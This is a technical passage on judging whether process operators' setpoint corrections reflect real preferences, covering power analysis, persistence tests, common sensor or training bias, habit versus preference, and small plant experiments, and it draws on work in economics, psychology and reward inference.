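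In one respect, a response is easier to estimate than an overall level, because each operator's offset cancels out of the comparison if every operator works in both conditions. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) reanalysed a study in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words, after seeing another string too briefly to notice it. The standard error was 3.8 milliseconds for the average reaction time, but only 0.56 milliseconds for the effect of a similar preceding string. People differed greatly in speed but very little in how much the preceding string helped them.

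Rare conditions provide little data even in a long log. Plant A had only thirteen starts in 7,578 hours, and the estimated effect of being two hours past a start had a standard error of 13%. At Plant B, which averaged 26 starts a year over three years, the standard error was 2%. Bushnell and Wolfram attribute the imprecision at Plant A to the small number of starts.

The shortage of data is worse for individual operators. Suppose that the invented column has six start-ups in half a year, with four corrections in each, and that offsets and shifts vary as much during start-ups as at other times. If six different operators handle the start-ups, the average start-up correction has a standard error of 0.48 °C. If two senior operators handle three each, the standard error rises to 0.66 °C, and the log has no start-up data on the other ten operators. Waiting for more start-ups helps only if different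 operators handle them.

### Calculating power by simulation

The formulas here give only a first estimate because real logs are uneven. Some operators work more than others, corrections cluster in bad weeks, and operators who cover for other crews link only some of the crews. Simulation can include all of this. Brysbaert and Stevens recommend it because it works for any design, and they demonstrate the R package simr, which uses artificial datasets to estimate the power of a model fitted with lme4. In their word study, the theoretical formula overestimated power. Samples of 40 people and 40 words drawn from the real data had an average power of 41%, against the usual target of 80%.

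For a correction log, the analyst can extend the simulation that checks the fitted model, again keeping the real rota and conditions:

1. Decide which result would change the controller. For the invented plant, this might be a common mean of at least +0.5 °C, because a smaller change would not be worth the disturbance.
2. Choose the target, either the present operators or operators in general.
3. Lay out the planned log, including the expected number of rare events and the operators likely to handle them.
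4. Choose the standard deviations from a range. For the invented operators, 0.57, 0.8 and 1.36 °C would cover the interval calculated earlier.
5. Generate the corrections. If the target is operators in general, draw new offsets in every run. If it is the present staff, keep the same twelve offsets and redraw only the shift effects and residuals.
6. Give some shifts the wrong name, at whatever rate a check of attendance records suggests.
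7. Fit the model, and keep the runs in which the software estimates a variance as zero, because leaving them out would bias the results.
8. Repeat at least 1,000 times and count how often the interval excludes zero. With 1,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 200 runs, the number in Brysbaert and Stevens's example, it is accurate to about 5.5.
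9. Repeat with a true common mean of zero. The interval should then exclude zero in about 5% of runs. If it does so in 15%, the model is overconfident and its power figures mean little.
10. Change one part of the plan at a time, such as the number of operators, the length of the log or the amount of cover between crews, and see which change helps most.

The analyst should also simulate the case in which ten operators want no change and two want +3.0 °C, and check whether the fitted offsets show this split. A plan with good power to detect a common mean of +0.5 °C can still fail to show whether that mean comes from all twelve operators or only two.

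## Whether persistence shows a real preference

Even with a precise estimate of the common mean, the analyst has to decide whether it reflects a shared plant objective. The analyst should measure persistence across operators, shifts and process states separately, because each kind rules out different explanations for a correction. Treating a correction as a genuine preference only if it recurs across all three, and otherwise as a habit or an accident, loses this distinction.

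### Persistence across operators

A correction that most operators make is unlikely to be one person's habit. The common mean is a poor measure of how many operators make a correction, because a strong habit in two operators can raise it as much as a mild preference shared by all twelve.

A better measure is how well the other operators' corrections predict each operator's corrections. The analyst fits the model without operator 1, predicts operator 1's corrections from the common mean and the process state, and compares the errors with those from predicting no correction. The analyst then repeats this for the other eleven operators.

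Suppose the common mean at the invented plant is +0.5 °C and the offsets have their usual standard deviation of 0.8 °C. Predicting zero for a left-out operator's long-run average gives a typical error of 0.94 °C. Predicting the mean of the other eleven gives 0.84 °C, which cuts the squared error by 21% and improves the prediction for about seven of the twelve operators. If two operators instead want +3.0 °C and the other ten want no change, predicting the mean cuts the squared error by less than 1% and makes the prediction worse for those ten.

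Leaving out shifts is a much easier test than leaving out operators. For individual corrections, which also contain shift effects and scatter, the typical error is 1.64 °C when predicting zero, 1.58 °C for a left-out operator, and 1.35 °C for a left-out shift when the operator has thirty other shifts in the fit. The last error is lower mainly because the fit already includes an estimate of that operator's offset. If crews are fixed, the analyst should leave out a whole crew at a time, because data from a left-out operator's crewmates would otherwise include the crew's routine and influence the prediction.

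### Persistence across shifts and process states

If an offset recurs over many shifts, a bad night, a single batch of feed or an operator trying something out can't explain it. The offset need not appear on every shift, since an operator who steadily wants +0.5 °C and makes four corrections per shift will still average below zero on about 28% of shifts. A reasonable way to measure persistence is to fit the model to the first half of the log and predict the second half, because a condition lasting a week or two cannot help that prediction.

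If a correction recurs across process states, it is not a response to passing conditions. The analyst can estimate the common mean separately for high and low feed, day and night, and summer and winter, or leave out one of these states and predict its corrections from the rest. If corrections average +0.9 °C at night and +0.1 °C by day, the overall mean of +0.5 °C describes neither. Each state needs corrections from most of the operators, because otherwise a difference between states may be a difference between operators.

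The table shows how some typical causes would fare.

| Cause of the correction | Recurs across operators | Recurs across shifts | Recurs across states | Should the controller copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's caution | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unusual batch of feed | Yes | No | No | Only for that feed |
| Sensor that reads 2 °C high | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistake taught by a shared trainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
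| Sound aim that everyone shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound aim that applies only at start-up | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, at start-up |
| Danger that one operator has noticed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why persistence is not sufficient

Corrections for a biased sensor may persist more consistently than those that reflect a real preference. If the sensor reads 2 °C high at every temperature, every operator has to add 2 °C in all conditions, whereas a real preference may vary with the price of energy. A controller that copied the +2.0 °C would run the column correctly until a technician recalibrated the sensor. After that, it would run the column 2 °C too hot. An undersized valve can also lead to persistent workarounds, as in Cox's example, where all three crews left two loops in manual.

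Even a test that predicts left-out operators cannot separate a real preference from a mistake they all learned in training. If all twelve operators learned the same mistake, a model fitted to eleven of them will predict the twelfth very well. It would also predict a new recruit trained by the present staff. An operator who learned the job at another site is a more useful test case, because that person's errors are less likely to match everyone else's.

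### Why persistence is not necessary

A sound preference may apply only in rare conditions. If six start-ups in half a year produce 24 of the invented plant's 1,440 corrections, and every operator rightly wants an extra 3.0 °C during a start-up, that preference raises the average correction by only 0.05 °C. A rule that required the same correction in all operating states would reject the preference.

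A sound preference may also belong to just one person. If only operator 2 has noticed the risk to purity, the other eleven operators' corrections will predict operator 2's badly, and the test will class operator 2's corrections as a habit.

### How common bias limits what a log can show

The sensor and the trainer both produce a common bias, and a short derivation shows how much it matters. Suppose that, in given conditions,

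correction = θ + κ + operator offset + noise

where θ is the shared preference and κ is the common bias, both in °C. Adding 0.3 to θ and subtracting 0.3 from κ leaves every correction unchanged. The log can therefore determine only the sum θ + κ, which is the common mean.

To say anything about θ, the analyst needs a view of κ from elsewhere. Suppose calibration records and knowledge of the training suggest that κ is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so that it probably lies within 1 °C of zero. If the common mean has a standard error of *s*, and the analyst has no prior view of θ, then

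uncertainty about θ = √(*s*² + 0.5²)

| Log at the invented plant | Standard error of the common mean (°C) | Uncertainty about the preference (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.256 | 0.562 |
| Half a year | 0.235 | 0.553 |
| One year | 0.233 | 0.552 |
| Unlimited corrections, twelve operators | 0.231 | 0.551 |
| Unlimited corrections and operators | 0 | 0.500 |

The uncertainty about the preference cannot fall below 0.5 °C, however long the log is. If the common mean is +0.5 °C, the half-year log gives an 82% probability that the preference is above zero, and unlimited data would raise this only to 84%. An analyst who ignored common bias would calculate 98% from the same half-year log. With unlimited data, the common mean would still have to be almost 1 °C for a 95% interval for the preference to exclude zero.

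A prior on θ lowers the limit slightly. If the analyst expects preferences to have a standard deviation of 1 °C around zero, the uncertainty can fall to 0.45 °C. The model then attributes 80% of any common mean to preference and 20% to bias. The two priors alone determine that split, so more data will not change it.

Knowledge from outside the log reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the 0.5 °C combines a sensor error of 0.4 °C with a training bias of 0.3 °C (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²). Calibrating the sensor to within 0.1 °C reduces the total to 0.32 °C, a bigger improvement than logging any number of further shifts could bring.

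### Whether behaviour can reveal preferences at all

The trade-off between θ and κ is a simple case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, errors included. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions, because a planner can be a fixed list of actions that ignores the reward.

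An operator who always raises 92.0 °C to 94.0 °C could therefore be any of the following:

- someone who wants a purer product and chooses sensibly;
- someone who wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed rule;
- someone whose only wish is to enter the numbers they do enter, and who succeeds every time;
- someone who wants an impure product and always picks the worst way to get it.

Watching the operator in more conditions doesn't help us choose between these descriptions, since each can be adjusted to fit whatever the operator does next. Rolland and colleagues could recover a reward from two environments because they assumed the experts acted almost optimally in both.

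An analyst cannot rule out the last three descriptions, absurd as they seem, by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. They show that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, because a program can build them from the behaviour with only a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite.

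They then argue that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. This conjecture has qualitative support but is open to dispute, because a reasonable explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. But the problem of reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture.

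They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong said that learning preferences always requires some supervision, meaning that somebody has to label at least part of the behaviour.

### Modest assumptions that help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions weak enough to be believable. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the person could still be pursuing the opposite of every apparent aim. They then added one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks. With either one, the impossibility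 result no longer obviously applies.

Shah and colleagues simulated short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident agents moving around a grid, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. Learning the planner could recover rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what people already know about human biases.

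An approximate model of people's errors can be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small mistake in such a model can cause a large mistake in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, the reward error consistently shrank as the model came closer to real behaviour.

A plant is a fairly favourable case because the list of believable aims is short, and nobody thinks the operators want an impure product. Under the prior on κ, the operators' shared error is zero on average and rarely more than 1 °C. This is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

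Observing people on tasks with a known reward can replace part of that assumption with a measurement. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of tennis, where it is safe to assume that a server wants to win the game. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the serves help to reveal what the server believes. The nearest equivalent at a plant is a training simulator in which the instructor knows the best setpoint. If the invented plant's operators averaged 0.4 °C above that setpoint in the simulator, their training would be a likely cause of much of the common mean. However, the simulator could not reveal an error in the real column's sensor. Shah and colleagues also caution that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

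### Inherited settings

Some settings persist because nobody touches them. Suppose the invented column also has an upper limit on steam flow, which stays where the last operator left it. Operator 2 lowers it from 10 to 9 t/h, and nobody changes it for the next ten days. A table of hourly values would show 240 hours at 9 t/h, possibly under all twelve operators' names, even though only Operator 2 chose that value and the other eleven may never have looked at it. The clamped limits at Boder's refinery could easily have looked like a consensus in such a table.

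The analyst should therefore count only active choices as support for the 9 t/h limit. An operator makes such a choice by entering the limit or by restoring it after it has changed, but not by leaving it alone at handover. The ten days contain one such choice.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains why inaction is so ambiguous, using a model of people choosing between two options:

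log-odds of choosing an option = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better the option would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the person gives to that difference, and η is a default, such as a tendency to leave things alone. Suppose operators change an inherited limit on 5% of shifts, which is a log-odds of −2.94. They could be giving the difference full attention (β = 1), with no default (η = 0), and judging a change to be worse by 2.94 (Δ = −2.94). Or a change could seem better by 1 after careful thought (Δ = 1), but they have a strong default against it (η = −3) and give the difference almost no attention (β = 0.06). Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate Δ, β and η, however many choices are observed.

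Low attention increases the number of choices needed to tell whether Δ is positive or negative, even when the analyst knows the attention level. That number grows roughly as 1/β², so operators with a tenth of the attention have to make about a hundred times as many choices.

How long people take to choose can indicate how much the options differ. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. The choice itself carried almost no information about the size of the difference. An analyst might record how long an operator had the limit's screen open before leaving the limit unchanged, although judging angles is very different from running a column.

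### Habit or a lasting difference

Active choices can also persist for a reason unrelated to the process. An operator who has corrected the same recommendation many times may keep doing so out of habit. Economists have studied this possibility since at least the 1970s. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations for why people who were employed in the past are more likely to be employed now. Under true state dependence, past work itself changes a person's later choices or opportunities, whereas under spurious state dependence, people differ in some lasting, unmeasured way that affects both their past and present employment.

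Heckman illustrates this with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means the event happens. In a correction log, a red ball would represent a correction.

| Urn scheme | What happens after each draw | Equivalent for operators |
|---|---|---|
| Identical urns | The person puts the ball back | Everyone is equally likely to correct, and the past predicts nothing |
| Different urns | The person puts the ball back | Operators differ in a lasting way |
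| Identical urns that respond to the draw | A red ball adds more red balls | Each correction makes the next more likely, as a habit would |
| Identical urns that change at random | Someone swaps some of the balls, whatever the draw | A slowly changing condition that nobody recorded, such as fouling |

Every scheme except the simplest produces a log in which past corrections predict present ones. Suppose half of the operators correct 80% of recommendations, the other half correct 20%, and no operator's past corrections affect their later ones. In the pooled log, an operator who corrected the last recommendation corrects the next one 68% of the time, and an operator who did not corrects it 32% of the time. Correcting once therefore appears to double the chance of correcting again, even though it has no effect.

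Giving each operator a separate intercept removes this illusion, because the analysis then compares operators only with themselves. However, this method needs long records. When operators have no habit, a linear regression underestimates the effect of the previous choice by about 0.25 with five occasions per operator, and by less than 0.01 with 120.

In Heckman's data on married women, past employment still influenced present employment for those beyond their childbearing years. Methods that controlled poorly for differences between people greatly overstated this effect. Heckman also found that the unmeasured influences faded over time, as with the urns that change at random, so permanent differences between people did not fully describe them.

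Separate intercepts cannot deal with slowly changing conditions. If fouling builds up over a week, an operator who corrects on Monday will probably correct on Tuesday too, even without a habit. A stronger test asks whether past *conditions* predict present choices:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *x*(now) + *k* · *x*(earlier) + *u*

This is the earlier equation for the probability of a correction, with a term added for a past condition such as an alarm. Suppose an alarm prompted a correction on Monday and cleared by Tuesday. If the operator is still more likely to correct on Tuesday than on other days with the same conditions, *k* is above zero, and the earlier correction may have started a habit. If *k* is near zero, there is no sign of a habit. The test works only if Monday's alarm has no effect on Tuesday's choice except through Monday's correction. It would fail if the fault outlasted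 its alarm, or if the alarm made the operator nervous for the rest of the week.

### What shoppers show about persistence

Much of the later evidence comes from shopping, where researchers can follow thousands of households as they repeatedly buy the same brand. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that this inertia remained after they allowed very flexibly for differences in taste, and that temporary but correlated changes in taste did not explain it. They therefore treated it as true state dependence and considered possible causes, including loyalty that grows from past purchases and the effort of searching for alternatives.

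Later work makes that conclusion seem less certain. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) examines the bias that arises when data begin after people have already formed their habits. A correction log has the same problem, because it usually begins long after the operators started work.

Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used hurricanes to test whether buying a brand creates loyalty to it, without having to model tastes. Before a hurricane, people stock up on bottled water, and shops appear to run out of some brands, so many buyers have to switch. If buying a brand creates loyalty, some of these buyers should stay with the new brand afterwards. Levine and Seiler followed 15,838 affected households through fourteen hurricanes and found that brand choices returned to their earlier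 pattern immediately. When they applied the usual kind of choice model to bottled water, they estimated a clear effect of past purchases, well outside the range that the hurricane data allowed.

Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) prove in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* that, without further assumptions, choice data are always compatible with no habit. After adding mild economic restrictions, they estimate that habit accounts for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the product categories they studied. In some categories, it accounts for more than 90% of repeat purchases.

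These studies disagree despite having far more people than any control room, so an analyst with twelve operators should not rely on a choice model to separate habit from preference. The hurricane study suggests a more practical test, which is to look at what operators do when a controller restarts and resets every limit to its documented value. If several operators independently put the steam limit back to 9 t/h, they have a continuing reason for it. If nobody does, the old value was probably just inherited. Restarts often follow trouble at the plant, so the analyst should wait until it is running normally before counting how many operators restore the limit. Their reason could also be a bad sensor rather than a preference.

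### Using persistence as a screen

Persistence is a good way to decide which corrections deserve attention first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst lists 100 recurring corrections from a group of plants. Without the analyst knowing it, 30 reflect sound preferences, 20 come from common bias and 50 have local causes such as one person's habit. All three persistence checks are passed by 80% of the corrections that reflect preferences, 90% of those that come from common bias and 4% of those with local causes.

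| Cause | On the list | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound preference | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Common bias | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Local cause | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 56 |

The share of sound preferences rises from 30% on the original list to 55% among those that pass, and local causes almost disappear. But the share of common biases also rises, from 20% to 41%, because common biases also produce persistent corrections. A controller that copied everything that passed would be wrong nearly half the time.

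Inspecting sensors and valves and asking who trained whom are therefore most useful for corrections that have already passed. If the analyst found 12 of the 18 common biases this way, 24 of the remaining 32 corrections (75%) would be sound preferences, and a small experiment could test the ones that matter most. Six of the 56 corrections that failed are also sound preferences, so the analyst should ask the operators about any failures that involve safety or a rare condition before discarding them.

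## Small experiments, and what the controller should learn from the result

A correction log covers only the conditions in which the plant ran. An experiment deliberately changes one of those conditions so that explanations which fit the log equally well predict different results. Experiments are worthwhile mainly for persistent corrections that would change the controller's objective if they reflected real preferences. Before any test, a process engineer should set the range in which it may run and the reading at which it stops. Operators should be able to overrule the controller throughout the test.

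### Varying the recommendation

Suppose operator 2 at the invented plant usually enters 94.0 °C when the controller recommends 92.0 °C. The operator may want 94.0 °C, or may add 2.0 °C to whatever the controller recommends. To find out which, the plant can randomly assign each shift a recommendation of 92.0 °C or 93.0 °C.

| Operator's behaviour | Setpoint at 92.0 °C recommended | Setpoint at 93.0 °C recommended | Change |
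|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a fixed value | 94.0 °C | 94.0 °C | 0 |
| Stays a fixed distance away | 94.0 °C | 95.0 °C | +1.0 °C |
| Accepts the recommendation | 92.0 °C | 93.0 °C | +1.0 °C |

If setpoints vary as much as corrections do at the invented plant, the estimated change in one operator's average setpoint has a standard error of 0.31 °C after fifteen shifts at each recommendation. That is usually small enough to distinguish a change of 1.0 °C from no change.

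Returning to a fixed value suggests a preference, although everyone may have learned that value from the same trainer. Staying a fixed distance away suggests a habit, but an operator who trusts the controller and thinks the sensor reads 2 °C high would do the same.

Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, randomly changed the default thermostat settings in an office building over one winter. Lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the setting that occupants chose by 0.38 °C on average. They also found that people who had adjusted their thermostats more often beforehand were less affected, and that lowering the default by 1 °C reduced the chosen settings more than lowering it by 2 °C, perhaps because a small change is easier to overlook. A plant should therefore not assume that operators would respond to a large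 change in the recommendation as they do to a small one.

The main cost is the extra steam on shifts with the higher recommendation. The approved band has to cover the operators' likely setpoints as well as the recommendations, because an operator who always adds 2.0 °C will enter 95.0 °C. Engineers should suspend the test during start-ups and alarms. They should remind operators that corrections are still welcome. *Nudgeable, to a degree* reports a similar experiment in university residence halls, where some residents kept the default only because they did not believe they could change it.

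### What consistent choices reveal

Economists have a method for interpreting choices that depend partly on the default. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) applies it to a company pension plan. When new employees had to opt in, 49.1% took part, compared with 85.9% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out.

An employee who joins under the opt-in rule has gone against the default, and so presumably wants the pension. By the same reasoning, the 14.1% who left under the opt-out rule presumably didn't want it. Together these groups make up the 63.2% of employees whose choice does not depend on the default. Among them, the share who want the pension is

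*Y*₀ / (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁) = 0.491 / (0.491 + 0.141) = 77.7%

where *Y*₀ is the share who choose an option when it is not the default, and *Y*₁ the share who choose it when it is. The formula works even though each employee faced only one of the defaults, but it needs four assumptions:

- **The default does not change what people want.** This is doubtful at a plant, where the recommendation is meant as advice. An operator may sensibly choose a higher setpoint because the controller recommended one. Goldin and Reck doubt that employees took the default as advice, because those who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the default rate. A plant could check whether operators keep choosing 93.0 °C after the recommendation returns to 92.0 °C.
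- **The default is unrelated to who faces it.** Choosing shifts at random takes care of this.
- **People who choose the same option under both defaults want that option.** A common bias breaks this assumption, because operators who all learned the same mistake will make it at either recommendation.
- **The default never pushes anyone the other way.** An operator who distrusts the controller might do the opposite of what it recommends. Without this assumption, the pension data show only that at least 35% of all employees want to join.

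For the invented column, a setpoint of 92.5 °C or above is "warm" and anything lower is "cool". We suppose the twelve operators respond to the two recommendations as follows.

| Operators | Usual choice at 92.0 °C recommended | Usual choice at 93.0 °C recommended | Preference revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Warm | Warm | Warm |
| 2 | Cool | Cool | Cool |
| 6 | Cool | Warm | None |

Four operators run warm at the lower recommendation and ten at the higher one, so the formula gives (4/12) / (4/12 + 2/12), or 67%. Every operator faced both recommendations, so the analyst could get the same figure by counting. Four of the six consistent operators prefer warm. Across all twelve, the share who prefer warm could be anything from 33%, if the other six all prefer cool, to 83%, if they all prefer warm.

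The other six may not split two to one, because people who follow a default may want something different from those who resist it. In the pension data, groups with more consistent employees also had a larger share who wanted to join. Goldin and Reck estimate that 71% of the employees swayed by the default want the pension if their preferences match those of consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race. If people follow the default because they have little at stake, the estimate is 56%. At a plant, the consistent operators may be the most experienced or just the most stubborn, and twelve people are too few to adjust for such differences.

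Goldin and Reck suggest learning more by changing something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily people are swayed but not what they want. In their hypothetical example about online privacy, 53% of the customers who were already consistent prefer to share their data, compared with only 25% of those who become consistent after such a change. A plant could make the setpoint quicker to change on some shifts and see what the newly consistent operators choose.

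Dividing setpoints into warm and cool also hides some behaviour. An operator who always adds 1.0 °C runs warm at both recommendations and so counts as consistent, but would enter only 92.0 °C if the controller recommended 91.0 °C. The analyst should also check the actual setpoints.

### Removing the supposed reason

If operators add 2.0 °C because the sensor reads 2 °C high, they should stop once a technician recalibrates it, but they should continue if they want a hotter column. With a month of data before and after the recalibration, the change in the invented operators' average correction has a standard error of about 0.15 °C. Each operator's offset cancels out of the comparison.

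Something else, such as the weather, may change in the same month, so it is useful to compare a similar loop where the technician checks the sensor and finds it accurate. If corrections fall there too, the recalibration was probably not the cause.

Recalibration is cheap, and a plant should recalibrate a doubtful sensor anyway, so this is often the best first test. Replacing a valve may have to wait for a planned shutdown. The main danger of recalibration is that an operator who keeps adding 2.0 °C afterward will run the column 2 °C hotter than before. A temporary upper limit on the setpoint and extra purity samples would guard against this.

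Psychologists use a similar procedure, called outcome devaluation, to test for habit. They train an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless or unpleasant, and see whether the behaviour continues. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that now makes it ill is acting from habit. As *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* explains, researchers give no feedback during the final test, so that participants cannot learn from the new results. None of the paper's five experiments made people's behaviour more habitual through long repetition.

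Continuing to work for a reward after it loses value is weaker evidence of habit than it looks. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one or three days to press keys for money, then made one of the rewards a loss. The amount of training made no difference, and most students adjusted their responses. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the loss. Two earlier studies had reduced the value of food by letting people eat their fill, and had classed most participants as acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this apparent habit also depended on how well the procedure had put people off the food.

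An operator who keeps adding 2.0 °C may likewise not have heard about the recalibration, or may not believe that it worked. Before calling the correction a habit, the plant should tell every operator about the recalibration, show them the result and ask whether they accept it. Unlike participants in the laboratory, operators will also see purity results and may gradually learn from them to stop, so the first few shifts after the repair are the most informative.

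Workload may also help show whether an operator is acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people fell back on old responses when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had time to prepare. The evidence is mixed, though, as *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two ways of testing this gave different results. Even so, an operator who adds 2.0 °C after the repair only in busy hours is more likely to be acting from habit than one who also adds it in quiet hours.

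### Giving everyone the same scenarios

A training simulator can give all twelve operators the same feed, alarms and recommendations, which is impossible under a normal shift rota. If a correction serves a shared aim, most operators should make it in the same scenarios. If it is a personal offset, the same operator should differ from the others in the same direction across scenarios. Differences in the log that arose only from who worked the difficult periods should disappear in the simulator.

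If each operator at the invented plant runs eight simulator scenarios twice, and setpoints scatter as much as on the real column, each operator's average has a standard error of 0.3 °C, the same as from eight ordinary shifts. The simulator is more efficient because it has no unrecorded impurities or other shift effects.

Nuclear operators have taken part in large tests of this kind. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014, describes crews responding to identical emergencies on a research simulator in Norway. In one scenario, a leaking tube let reactor coolant into a steam generator. One of 14 crews took too long to identify and isolate the generator. When the researchers added a second fault and removed the usual radiation readings, seven of the 14 took too long.

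*Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis* (Joe and Boring, 2014) argues that differences between operators have causes that researchers can find, so models should not treat them as random. It cites research in which crews that followed procedures word for word were faster on simple tasks but slower on complex ones. A plant's experiments should therefore include both simple and complex scenarios, because operators who agree on routine problems may disagree on hard ones.

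The simulator also has to resemble the real control room. In the hardest scenario on Amazu and colleagues' formaldehyde simulator, participants with a system for prioritising alarms made fewer errors than those without one, even though both groups faced the same fault. The nuclear crews were smaller than usual and worked on unfamiliar screens.

This test poses no risk to the column, but it takes operators off shift and needs someone to build realistic scenarios. Operators may also behave more cautiously when they know someone is watching, or less cautiously because no real product is at stake.

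### Moving operators between crews

Having an operator cover shifts with another crew can separate a crew's routine from its members' offsets when the normal rota has not. In the earlier example, if operator 2 joins a crew with no routine, the operator's +2.0 °C should drop to about +1.0 °C if crew A's routine is responsible, and stay at +2.0 °C if personal offsets are. With thirty shifts in crew A and fifteen in the other crew, the change could be estimated with a standard error of about 0.27 °C.

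Studies of doctors who move suggest the answer may lie in between. *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2018) followed cardiologists who moved between American regions where doctors treated similar patients differently. For each percentage point of difference between the regions, the movers' practice changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points in the first year. *What Causes Geographic Variation in Drug Prescribing?* (Beheshti and Neller, 2023) found that doctors who moved also became more like their new colleagues, but that factors specific to each doctor explained about 60–70% of the variation in drug spending.

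Equipment may explain part of the contrast. A cardiologist's choices depend on what the hospital can provide, while writing a prescription needs little equipment. A plant should therefore move operators between crews that use the same console. Otherwise, a change in their corrections may reflect the equipment. The plant should also give operators time to adapt, since a single cover shift may only show habits from the old crew.

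Swapping two operators keeps both crews at full strength. The plant should choose the pair at random from those qualified for both positions, preserve normal rest periods, and avoid swaps around start-ups. Even though nobody changes the equipment, the test carries a safety risk because it may disturb a crew that works well together. In the nuclear study, how crew members worked together was an important cause of differences in performance.

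### Asking for a reason

The easiest test to set up is a short console question after a correction, asking whether the reason was purity, steam, a suspected fault, an instruction, usual practice or something else. An operator with a real preference should give reasons that fit the conditions, while one acting from habit might choose "usual practice". The correction should take effect before the question appears, and the system should never ask during an alarm. Asking about one correction in four would produce about one question per shift at the invented plant.

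Hospitals already ask doctors and pharmacists why they override drug warnings, but the answers are often uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 37.7% of overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason. The most common choice, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which explains almost nothing. Staff typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters.

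A plausible reason for an override may not be a good one. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, the most common reason for overriding a warning was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk or might not work properly together.

Operators' reasons for their corrections are most useful for choosing the next test. If an operator blames the sensor, recalibrating it should end the correction. If the operator keeps making the correction, the stated reason was probably incomplete or wrong. Managers should not use these reasons to assess staff, because operators would soon learn to give the ones that attract the fewest questions.

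### Corrections as soft evidence

Even a well-meant, deliberate correction may be worse than what the controller was going to do. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took control whenever they thought it needed help. A separate learned model then scored each action by estimating how close it brought the robot to success. The human action beat the robot's own in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal.

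These percentages do not apply directly to plants, because eight people steering a robot arm with a handheld controller are doing a different job from experienced operators entering setpoints. Some of the corrections also followed a different but workable approach, such as grasping an object from the other side, which the scoring model may have undervalued. But the participants had controlled robots remotely before, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the percentages.

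People were better at noticing that something was wrong, and tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for acting like the human, and separately estimates its success at the task alone. The bonus matters less as people intervene less often. The method learned faster than those that copied the corrections.

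*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea on a real robot. Human corrections determine when the robot adjusts its movements and which kinds of adjustment it tries, but task success determines the adjustment it finally makes. Over 36 trials, the success rate was 33% for the original robot, 31% for a version that imitated the corrections, and 75% for the version that learned from success. The imitating version also had more freedom of movement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation.

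At a plant, corrections could similarly show that the controller does badly at high feed on cold nights and that operators respond by changing the temperature. Purity and steam use, measured within the approved band, should then determine the size of the change.

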